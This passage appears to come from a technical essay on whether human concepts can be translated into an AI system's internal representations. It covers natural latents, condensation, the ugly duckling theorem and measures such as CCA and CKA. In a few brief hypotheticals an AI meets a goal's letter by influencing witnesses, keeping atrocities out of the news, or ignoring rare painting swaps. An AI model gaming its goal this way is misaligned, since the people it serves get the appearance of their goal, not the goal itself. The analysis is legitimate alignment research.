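Sterkenburg describes a related guarantee for prediction. Give each predictor i in a collection a starting weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Average all the predictions using these weights, and after each digit shift weight towards the predictors that did well. Under logarithmic scoring, where the penalty is −log of the probability given to the digit that occurred, the average's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most

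−log w(i).

With logarithms to base 2, the average's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1,024 by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. If the collection contains every computable predictor, the average can learn every computable pattern, but by Putnam's argument it cannot itself be computable.

So a universal format exists, but this doesn't guarantee that any mind has the resources to use it. The format is also a poor classification, since it puts every abstraction in a single type.

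### Cognitive realms and universal syntax

Differences between minds could go deeper than individual concepts or types. In *Are there cognitive realms?* (2022), the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks whether there are "realms", meaning fundamentally different modes of thinking that are each unlimited in what they can come to understand. A realm is a way of thinking, not a subject matter, so one mind could do both chemistry and law within a single realm.

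The essay offers only tentative examples. Biological evolution adapts species to their surroundings without anything much like beliefs. Michel Foucault described people with aphasia trying to sort coloured skeins of wool. They group some by shade and others by softness or length, then break up the groups and start again, because no single principle holds the arrangement together. That would be a strange way to think, though probably not an unlimited one.

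The argument for realms is that the parts of a mind adapt to each other. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where strong decks rely on cards that work well together. A deck made from half of one strong deck and half of another would probably be much weaker than either. If minds work like this, a type of abstraction might be useful only alongside the rest of the system that produced it, and translating it alone would lose much of its value.

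On the other hand, every mind faces the same limits on what it can infer from evidence and compute in a given time, which may lead them all to similar solutions. Any mind can also simulate another, perhaps in a weaker form. Benson-Tilsen does not know whether realms exist and calls the essay especially speculative, so it establishes little more than that the question is worth asking.

A reviewer of the essay replies using the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The reviewer treats minds as learning algorithms and separates their semantics from their syntax. Semantics covers what an algorithm learns, what data it receives and what counts as success. Syntax covers the hypotheses it can consider and the initial probability it assigns to each. A syntax is universal if every other syntax that allows efficient learning can be efficiently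 translated into it. The reviewer calls the existence of such a syntax "a wide open question".

This is probably the closest anyone has come to stating the problem of a universal set mathematically. It improves on the invariance theorem because it requires the translation to be efficient. It also leaves out hypotheses that no mind could feasibly learn.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes the properties a solution might have and calls it a "frugal universal prior". The prior should favour simple hypotheses but be rich enough to describe the real world. It should be feasible to find a nearly optimal way to act under each hypothesis and, at least where no mistake is irreversible, to learn which hypothesis is true. Using programs for a universal machine as the hypotheses makes the prior rich enough but not feasible, since a program can use unlimited resources or never stop.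 Kosoy adds that simply imposing a time limit on the programs doesn't work well.

One of Kosoy's candidate languages builds complex environments with two operations. One places non-interacting parts side by side, and the other arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. The time needed to find the best behaviour grows only polynomially with the length of the description. This is encouraging, but the language still needs more operations, as well as proofs that a system could learn with it. Kosoy also finds it plausible that deep learning methods such as transformers, the design behind most language models, already learn with a frugal universal prior. If so, today's AI systems may already have a syntax into which ours translates, though nobody has proved it.

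The reviewer also suggests that people may not need to worry about syntaxes stronger than their own. Any syntax people can devise is plausibly no stronger, since discovering it suggests a way to embed it in human thought. Even if there are many realms, most systems people build would then belong to ours.

The suggestion is less reassuring for systems that people train. An engineer can define the set of all networks with a trillion adjustable weights in a few lines, but nobody could follow what most of those networks compute. The engineer has embedded the syntax in human thought in the sense that a person can understand the definition, but the embedding isn't efficient, and efficiency was the reason for asking for more than the invariance theorem provides. The suggestion also covers only syntaxes that people devise, so it would not apply if AI systems designed their successors.

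A similar dispute exists about human learning. Radical concept nativism, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, holds that people cannot learn truly new basic concepts, because they can only frame a guess about a new concept in terms of concepts they already have. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses computer science and information theory to argue that people do learn new concepts in an important sense. Part of its case concerns expressive power, which matters here too because a mind may be able in principle to build a concept and still not have it, just as an apprentice who knows every operation of a programming language does not yet have every program that can be written in it.

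### Whether an untranslatable scheme makes sense

In *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) argued that we cannot make sense of a way of thinking that has no translation into ours. A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts for organising experience, much like an ontology. Davidson held that speakers of different languages can share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other, so two schemes would differ only where translation failed.

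George Wrisley's *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) sets out Davidson's argument in numbered premises, which deal separately with complete and partial failure of translation. In the complete case, nothing in a language can be translated. Its defenders might say that it still organises the world, or that it fits the world. But organising a wardrobe means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in the world, which gives a translator somewhere to start. Fitting the world amounts to being true, and Davidson thinks we have no idea what it would be for a language to be true but untranslatable.

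If only part of a language resists translation, an interpreter has to rely on the rest. Davidson thinks interpreters can make sense of strangers only by assuming that the strangers are right about most things. When a stranger then seems to say something false, the stranger may be mistaken or may be using a different concept. Davidson sees no clear way to decide between these, so partial failure does not establish a difference of scheme either. An interpreter who succeeds has no need to speak of two schemes. Davidson remarks that Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions change how scientists see the world, described the older views perfectly well in modern language.

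Davidson's argument counts against the idea of an AI system whose thoughts we could recognise as thoughts but never interpret. For Cappelen and Dever's mapmaking system, it implies that either people work out what the system's symbols mean, or they have no reason to call its output a map. But the second outcome would not reassure someone relying on the system, because internal states can cause harm whether or not anyone can interpret them.

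A universal set also has to allow translation in both directions between people and AI systems. People can translate every distinction the museum's system makes into their own terms, but the system cannot represent what makes a painting an original. Davidson's argument mostly concerns whether we can interpret others, whereas giving an AI system a goal requires translating our abstractions into the system's.

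*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes the inference that languages share a conceptual scheme if they can be translated into each other. It accepts for the sake of argument that there are no untranslatable languages, but uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples to his conclusion that there are no alternative schemes. It holds that his argument depends on an equivocation.

Two schemes might differ even if everything in one can be translated into the other. For example, every Roman numeral has an Arabic equivalent, but the usual method of long multiplication works column by column and has no direct counterpart for CXLVII times XXIX. A person who had only Roman numerals could name the same numbers but would find some calculations much harder. The invariance theorem allows much larger differences of this kind, since two universal machines can express all the same rules at very different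 lengths. If Davidson is right, a universal set becomes more plausible in principle, but how unwieldy it would be remains unknown.

### Whether any classification is privileged

Even with a universal format, people would still have to decide which abstractions belong to the same type. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that grouping things by how much they have in common works only if some properties count for more than others. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem.

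Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. If we identify a predicate with the set of things it applies to, three objects have 2³ = 8 predicates:

{}, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D}, {A, B, D}.

The two swans jointly satisfy exactly two of these predicates, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Swan A and the duckling also jointly satisfy two, {A, D} and {A, B, D}, as do swan B and the duckling, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. By this count, a swan is no more like the other swan than like the duckling. The same is true however many birds we add, because any two of n objects jointly satisfy 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

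Logic alone doesn't distinguish {A, B}, the property of being a swan, from {A, D}, which seems an arbitrary pair. If we count {A, B} three times and everything else once, the swans get a similarity of 4 and the other pairs stay at 2. Giving the extra weight to {A, D} instead would make A and D the most similar pair. In the same way, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes are given enough weight.

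The theorem also applies to abstractions. If the three objects are the concepts "dog", "snow" and "Fido", then "dog" shares exactly as many predicates with "Fido" as with "snow". Classing "dog" and "snow" as one type because both group things by likeness gives special weight to how a concept groups things. A classification by subject would put "dog" with "Fido" instead.

Giving shorter predicates more weight is not a neutral choice. Which of two predicates is shorter can depend on the universal machine used, whenever the difference in length is within the constants of the invariance theorem. A proposal on the funding site Manifund, *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta*, objects to Kolmogorov complexity partly for this sort of reason, since it gives no proper local ordering of hypotheses, and also notes that it is not computable. Sterkenburg similarly calls it a basic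 lesson of machine learning that every learning method needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

Some weights are still better than others. Someone who meets a tiger in the jungle is better off treating it like other tigers. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis amounts to the claim that the physical world makes certain weights more useful for almost any mind that needs to make predictions. The ugly duckling theorem is compatible with this claim because it rules out only classifications based on logic alone.

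A universal set of types also doesn't have to be the only correct one. Binary and decimal numerals can both express every whole number, and neither is more correct than the other. Designers checking whether a goal carries over could likewise use any set of types that covers both the goal and the system, and use the goal to decide which properties of an abstraction matter most. Whether an abstraction covers the past matters a great deal for the museum, but it may hardly matter for a robot that only has to keep a room at 20 °C.

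## When an abstraction can be translated between minds

Designers who cannot list every type of abstraction might still be able to prove that a particular abstraction will translate into any system that meets certain conditions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this sort in *Natural Latents*. They consider two minds, Alice and Bob, that predict the same observations but may explain them with different latent variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, such a guarantee means that Bob's abstractions contain enough information to determine the value of Alice's variable. Any goal that depends only on that variable can then be expressed in Bob's abstractions, whatever their types.

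### Natural latents

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what the minds observe, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent for someone who knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone determines Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything one part reveals about the other, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Two well-separated regions give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the remaining details of one region don't help predict the other.

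In practice, the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known. The redundancy error is H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Given the bias, the halves are independent, so mediation holds exactly. The bias can also be estimated closely from either half alone. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each half will typically contain 350 heads, give or take about 10, which gives an estimate within roughly two percentage points. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the first half provides about 3.9 bits of information about it, and the second half adds only about half a bit. If we instead treat the 1,000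 flips as separate variables, the bias is not a natural latent over them, because a single flip provides very little information about it.

No finite number of flips reveals the bias to ten decimal places, so the redundancy condition can hold only for a rounded bias. If we round to the nearest tenth, the two halves will usually give the same value, unless the bias is close to a boundary such as 0.65. But rounding slightly weakens mediation, because among coins with a rounded bias of 0.7, one that gives 370 heads in the first half will probably give more than 350 in the second.

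A looser definition avoids rounding by requiring only that someone who has seen one half learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other. Latents that meet this definition are called stochastic, and those that meet the stricter one deterministic. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but only a deterministic latent has a value that each half nearly determines. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever a stochastic latent exists, so does a comparably good deterministic one, but one step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported in January 2026 that a long search had found no counterexample, and *Redux* gave a new proof that August. A reader pointed out in a comment on the new proof that the guarantee depends on how the errors are added up, and can fail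 if the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one.

### The translation theorem

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂.
2. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
3. Each mind's latent variable satisfies mediation, so it fully explains how the two parts are related.

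Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Λᴬ is natural and Bob's latent Λᴮ has some value b. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both always equal Λᴬ, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Λᴬ therefore has just one value for each b, which makes it a function of Λᴮ.

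For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent. Mediation then holds trivially, because anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Bob could also use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The first half of the proof doesn't require Alice's latent to satisfy mediation, so any fact that can be learned from either part alone is a function of Bob's latent, even if it explains little about how the parts are related. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen the second batch can almost always tell whether most of the first batch came up heads, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about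 0.12 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

The theorem guarantees that a function exists but does not limit its length, so the translation might be too long for training to find. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that two minds trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Another weakness of the approximate version is that it averages errors over what the minds expect to observe. Suppose Alice thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone has swapped the museum's painting for a copy. Her uncertainty about this is only 0.011 bits, so Bob could ignore swaps completely and still meet a tolerance of 0.02 bits. If Bob then starts looking for cheap ways to keep a painting on the wall, swaps will no longer be rare.

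The second assumption, that both minds make the same predictions, is the most demanding. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) covers the case where the predictions agree only approximately. Suppose Alice and Bob are each about to receive two files of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the second file is a copy of the first, and Bob is almost certain that the files are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the size of the files, but Alice's natural latent is the entire content of a file and Bob's is empty.

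One can defend this result as correct behaviour, since a little decisive evidence should sometimes change how a mind divides up the world. For example, a single experiment might settle which of two theories of the brain is right. But this defence does not help with translation, because a person and an AI system will have seen different evidence, and a system is most useful when it predicts things people can't.

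### A fact without a natural latent

Suppose two witnesses each say whether a driver ran a red light. Each says yes half the time, and they agree 82% of the time. All four combinations of answers occur, so the only variable that can be worked out with certainty from either answer alone is a constant. A constant does not explain the correlation between the answers, so there is no exact natural latent.

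Alice explains the answers by a hidden fact, whether the driver ran the light. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the driver did and that each witness independently gets it right 90% of the time, so they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Bob's latent is just the first witness's answer, which the second witness matches 82% of the time. Both models satisfy mediation and make identical predictions about the answers.

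Now Alice asks Bob to fine only the drivers who ran the light. Bob has no variable for whether a driver ran the light. The closest one is the first witness's answer, and if Bob uses it, one fine in ten will go to an innocent driver, by Alice's estimate. More cases with two witnesses each would not show Bob what is missing, because he already predicts the witnesses' answers as well as Alice does.

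Alice could instead state the goal in terms both minds share, by asking Bob to fine the drivers whom both witnesses accuse. But Bob could then do well at that goal by influencing the witnesses, just as Wentworth's system in *The Pointers Problem* could do well by keeping genocides out of the news.

More witnesses would help. If 1,000 people saw the junction and each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority in either half of the group would almost certainly be right. Whether the driver ran the light would then be very close to a natural latent over the two halves. If Bob predicted both halves correctly and his latent explained the relation between them, he would have to represent whether the driver ran the light.

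The same goes for the museum's painting. If a perfect swap leaves no trace except in the thief's memory, the theorem does not imply that another mind will represent it. A real swap would probably also leave traces such as camera footage and a forger's receipts, and representing the swap would help a system that had to predict several of them. So a goal about the past is safer if the past has left several independent records. Without a natural latent, an AI system may still learn the variable that the goal needs, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

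### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts have in common. Most descriptions of the world need many variables, each relevant to some things and not to others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers this more general case. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory by comparing a mind to an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

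If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, the clerk has to carry the explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Putting the explanation in a third notebook with both tags avoids this. In the mathematical version, the answers are the given variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount of text is measured in bits. The amount of text needed to answer a set of questions can never be lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

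*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three more flips then pick three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A mind that stores every word separately needs two bits for each, so reading the first two words takes four bits. Together they contain only three bits of information, because both include the topic. If the mind stores the topic once and tags it with all three words, reading the first two takes three bits. If it tags the topic with only the second and third words, reading the first two takes four bits again.

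Eisenstat's main theorem is that minds with good condensations of the same variables will have corresponding concepts. For any set of the given variables, each mind has a bundle of latent variables, made up of the one that bears on exactly that set and all those that bear on a larger set containing it. If both condensations are perfect, each mind's bundle is a function of the other's. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that agreement between natural latents is the special case where each mind has a single shared variable.

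This is an advance for translating whole ontologies, since it allows for concepts at many scales. However, a perfect condensation requires any one observation to determine every latent variable that bears on it, which is as strict as redundancy. Demski warns that some data have no good condensation, even approximately. Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time. No arrangement of notebooks records these three facts perfectly. Knowing one switch's position doesn't help predict the other's or whether the light is on, so a shared notebook would include unneeded text whenever a visitor asked about only one of them. Three separate notebooks would contain three bits, while the facts contain only two, because any two of them determine the third.

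Demski also notes that the theory accounts for the effort of retrieving information but not the effort of computing with it. Eisenstat apparently regards Wentworth's approach as too objective, and prefers to look for what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent things. Demski adds that the mathematics so far does not reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latent variables.

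*Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a case where the match is looser. In a random walk, a point moves one step up or down at each moment. One mind could describe the walk by recording the point's position near the middle of the walk, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another mind could choose slightly different moments and get an equally good description. Each variable in the first description then depends mostly on a few variables in the second, instead of matching just one. If human and AI concepts are related like this, a dictionary that pairs single concepts would fail even though a translation exists.

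Kirchner also tried the condensation score on GPT-2 small, comparing several ways of extracting features from the model's activity. These included sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are rarely active, and principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation. The autoencoder scored best on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis scored best on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words was being repeated, because a few broad features describe a choice among 50 words better than a few narrow ones. These are sensible results for a scoring method, but Kirchner did not test the claim that matters for translation, which is that two good representations contain the same concepts.

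### Choosing what to compare

Kirchner found that no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately on random 12-token stretches of web text, and thinks the choice of variables explains this. Concepts in ordinary text rarely line up with a fixed position in a random window, so comparing phrases or clauses might give a different result. Natural latents also depend on which variables are chosen, and neither theory provides a method for choosing them.

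*Natural Abstractions*, a review by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, criticises gaps in Wentworth's theory and its relation to alignment. The review separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant or conserved information describes those abstractions well. It also gives an example of how abstractions might not be distinct, contrary to Wentworth's expectation. One mind might track a gear's speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two, and the weights could vary continuously.

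The translation theorem does not cover this case. Speed and temperature are both redundant across two halves of a gear, so any mind that fully explains how the halves are related must determine both. A mind that tracks only the weighted sum does not fully explain the relation, so it violates the theorem's third assumption. An AI system with limited memory might well be such a mind.

Many everyday concepts also seem to fail the redundancy condition, since one atom does not reveal whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Requiring only that we can recover the concept from all the parts except one is too weak, because people can recognise a dog from far less than that. An intermediate condition seems right, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The obvious way to formalise this has counterexamples, in which any 2% of the parts reveal a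 message but no single part reveals anything. Limiting how much information each part can hold might fix this. Another solution is to choose larger parts, since a piece of tissue containing DNA identifies a dog, as does each half of a video of one.

Even a perfectly natural latent may be of no interest. If one artist copies a pattern of green lines from another artist's painting, the pattern is a natural latent over the two paintings. The world contains a huge number of variables like this, and most minds will ignore nearly all of them. One reply is that some latents are natural over much larger regions of space and time, so more minds have a reason to track them. This reply works well for temperature but less well for things people value, which can be as small and local as a promise between two friends.

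Jenner and colleagues mention a related speculation by Charlie Steiner that there may be too many similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment, or that AI systems may not learn enough of them. It is also unclear what makes two latents instances of one concept. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* observes that a marker's redness may be natural over the parts of the marker, and a car's redness over the parts of the car. It proves a theorem meant to help explain why both count as "red", but leaves the connection to the example for later. Until someone makes that connection, a natural latent is closer to a fact about one object than to a general concept.

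A mind's goals affect which variables it tracks, as Wentworth has accepted. A gear is useful to a mechanic because pushing one tooth turns the whole gear, but a mind that never needed to move anything might not track the gear's angle. The theorem allows for this because it applies only after both minds have decided to predict the same two things. A delivery company's AI system might need to predict traffic and fuel use but not whether its drivers feel respected. Nothing would then require it to have a variable from which the drivers' feelings could be derived.

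Steve Byrnes, another critic whom the review cites, argues that the programme does not address the most important bottlenecks in alignment. One difficulty is that "good" and "seems good but isn't" could both be natural latents. A system would then represent both, and its designers would still have to make sure its goal used the first.

### The argument from physics

A more radical objection is that there may be no single hierarchy of abstractions in the world for different minds to converge on. On this view, even the standard example of a natural abstraction, the relation between thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, depends on choices and assumptions that don't follow from facts about the molecules alone. This relation is supposed to be the best case of one level of description following from another. Yet to define the entropy of a gas, a physicist must decide which arrangements of molecules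 to group together, and different observers could group them differently. To explain why entropy increases, the physicist must also assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

Physicists often describe an older theory as a limiting case of a newer one. Some of these limits are singular, meaning that what happens at the limit differs in kind from what happens on the way to it, so the newer description doesn't gradually turn into the older one. For example, quantum theory predicts a pattern of bright and dark fringes when light or matter passes through two slits. If we imagine Planck's constant shrinking to zero, the fringes become finer but not fainter, so they never fade into the smooth pattern of classical physics. The smooth pattern appears only if a detector averages over the fringes. If physics is a patchwork of theories like this, each with its own objects and causes,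 then gathering more data at more scales might never produce one consistent ontology.

The argument is stronger for some parts of physics than for others. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is the first term in the relativistic series, and the other terms shrink smoothly to a negligible size as speeds fall. The argument is also an objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis and does not affect the theorem, which requires only two parts of the world and a variable that satisfies its conditions, not a complete hierarchy. If two regions of a gas give nearly the same estimate of temperature and are otherwise independent, then temperature is an approximate natural latent over them, whatever the correct theory of molecules is.

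However, the argument raises doubts about whether the theorem's assumptions will hold. Every observation depends on an instrument with a particular scale and sensitivity, and people choose what to record. Today's AI systems learn mostly from photographs, text and code that people made, so they share many observations with us. A future system might learn mainly from sensors that work at other scales. It could predict its own data extremely well without having to predict the observations from which we infer that somebody is in pain.

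### What the theorem implies about types and values

The translation theorem is attractive as a reply to the pessimist mainly because it applies whatever types of abstraction a mind uses. Suppose X₁ is a video of Fido on Monday and X₂ is a video of him on Friday. If each video reveals which dog it is, then any mind that fully explains how the videos are related must have information that determines which dog it is. This holds whether the mind tracks individuals through time or uses a type of abstraction that people have never thought of. Designers can know that a translation exists without knowing which type the mind uses.

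But the theorem requires a separate check of the two conditions for each concept, over a particular pair of observations. Showing that temperature translates does not show that every summary of a large system does, and showing that Fido's identity translates does not show that a painting's identity does. A universal set of types, by contrast, would cover a concept as soon as someone had classified it.

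Some of the things people value would probably pass. If Ann promises to pay Ben £10, both of them usually remember it, so either memory reveals the promise. The two memories will also share other details of the conversation, so the promise may not satisfy mediation. But redundancy is enough for a mind that explains both memories to determine the promise. A promise that only Ben remembers is harder to translate, and so is the difference between a sincere smile and a convincing insincere one. People care about such facts because they can be true without anyone else being able to tell.

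Other values may not correspond to a single variable. Two people can agree on every detail of a law and still disagree about whether it reduces freedom. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are temperatures, colours, coins and dice. Neither their work nor Eisenstat's theory shows that harm, freedom or ownership is the same kind of variable.

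## Comparing model internals by correlation

The translation theorem assumes that two minds make the same predictions, which no two trained models do exactly. A more direct approach is to measure how similar the models' internal representations are. A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces a number, its activation, in response to an input. To compare two models, researchers give both the same n inputs and record each model's activations in a table, X for the first model and Y for the second, with one row per input and one column per unit.

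The rows of the two tables correspond because they come from the same inputs, but the columns do not. The models may have different numbers of units, and the fifth unit in one is usually unrelated to the fifth unit in the other. Every method therefore needs a rule for which differences between the tables to ignore, and this rule affects what a score means.

### Single units and combinations of units

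The simplest method finds the best match for each unit by calculating the correlation between its activations and those of every unit in the other model, and keeping the highest. The result doesn't depend on the order of the units, or on the average or scale of any unit's activations.

This method can miss information that both models have. Suppose the inputs are rectangles whose heights and widths vary independently with equal variance. One model has a unit for height and a unit for width, while the other has a unit for height plus width and a unit for height minus width. Either pair of activations determines the other, but no unit in one model has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the other. If each unit in the second model mixed 100 such features equally, the highest correlation would be 0.1.

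Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem by comparing weighted sums of units:

1. Choose weights for the units in each model so that the two weighted sums have the highest possible correlation.
2. Repeat this with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller model has no more to offer.
3. Average the correlations, or their squares.

The two rectangle models get a CCA score of 1. The score stays the same under any reversible linear change, such as rotating, stretching or mixing the units. One drawback is that CCA gives equal weight to a pattern that accounts for nearly all of a model's activity and one that accounts for almost none.

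*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) added a step to deal with this. Singular vector CCA first finds the directions in which each model's activations vary most, keeps enough to account for 99% of the variance, and applies CCA to those. In two small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the most active units looked quite different, but the best-matched combinations of units were almost identical. In an image classifier, 25 such combinations gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units of a layer.

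### Perfect correlation by chance

CCA needs far more inputs than units to give a meaningful correlation. For example, if two units have activations (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) on three inputs, a weighted sum of them can produce any three numbers that add up to zero. Weights of 4.5 and 0.5 produce (5, −1, −4), so CCA gives a correlation of 1 with those numbers, whatever they stand for. The same is true of any three numbers that aren't all equal, because subtracting their average makes them add up to zero without changing the correlation.

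The same thing happens with 10 inputs and 9 random units. Once we subtract each unit's average, its 10 activations add up to zero, so any nine of them determine the tenth. Nine random units are enough to reproduce any set of activations, so they correlate perfectly with a language model's activations, ten days of rainfall, or another set of random numbers.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that any measure that ignores all reversible linear changes gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent units as inputs. The problem fades only gradually as inputs are added. For unrelated random units, the average squared correlation is p/(n − 1), where p is the number of units in the larger model and n is the number of inputs. This equals 1 for 9 units and 10 inputs, and 0.5 for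 500 units and 1,001 inputs. The extra step in SVCCA helps only if a few directions account for most of the variance.

### The arrangement of the inputs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose, compares how each model arranges the inputs. For every pair of inputs, it multiplies their activations unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives each model an n × n table of similarities between inputs, and CKA measures how well the two tables match. If we first subtract each unit's average, the formula is

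CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Rotations and uniform changes of scale don't affect CKA, so it also gives the two rectangle models a score of 1. But stretching in one direction does affect it. If one model has units for height and width, and another has units for height and ten times the width, CCA still gives 1 but CKA gives 0.71, because width now dominates the second model's similarities.

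Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was its counterpart. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, SVCCA 10–15% and CCA 1–11%, depending on the version. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, another kind of network. The classifier results are a good reason to prefer CKA for finding corresponding layers, but they don't establish that corresponding layers contain the same concepts.

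CKA can also be high by chance. With 10 inputs, two unrelated sets of 9 random units score about 0.5 on average. Two unrelated sets of 1,024 random units score about the same with 1,024 inputs.

The mutual nearest neighbours method uses only part of the arrangement. For each input, it lists the k other inputs that each model places closest and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all n inputs. Unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, however many units they have. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01.

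| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Unit matching | Single units | Order of the units, and each one's average and scale |
| CCA | Weighted sums of units | Any linear change that can be undone |
| SVCCA | Weighted sums, after dropping low-variance directions | Linear changes within the directions it keeps, and everything in those it drops |
| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | Rotation and uniform scaling |
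| Mutual nearest neighbours | Lists of the k closest inputs | All distances, as long as the lists stay the same |

### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used unit matching to test whether language models develop the same neurons. They chose favourable conditions, comparing five models with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting point. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and measured the correlation between each neuron and its best match in each of the other models. They then subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other models, was more than 0.5.

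In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT2-small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same method at successive stages of training to follow how universality emerges.

The models may have contained the same information in different mixtures, as with the rectangles, so these low percentages don't mean that their concepts were mostly different. Raghu and colleagues found that even 100 units of one layer gave lower accuracy than the layer's 20 most important combinations of units. This means that much of the information was spread over many units.

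The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, some to medical text, and some to the current token's position in the text. These arguably involve different types of abstraction, since "medical text" groups passages by similarity and position does not. The correlations only identified which neurons matched, so Gurnee and colleagues had to examine which inputs activated a neuron to find out what it did.

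### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, the shadows are images and text.

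"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. It then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. A mutual nearest-neighbour metric measured whether the two kinds of model grouped the image-caption pairs in the same way. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

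The highest score was 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. That is well above chance but far below 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap below 1 was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

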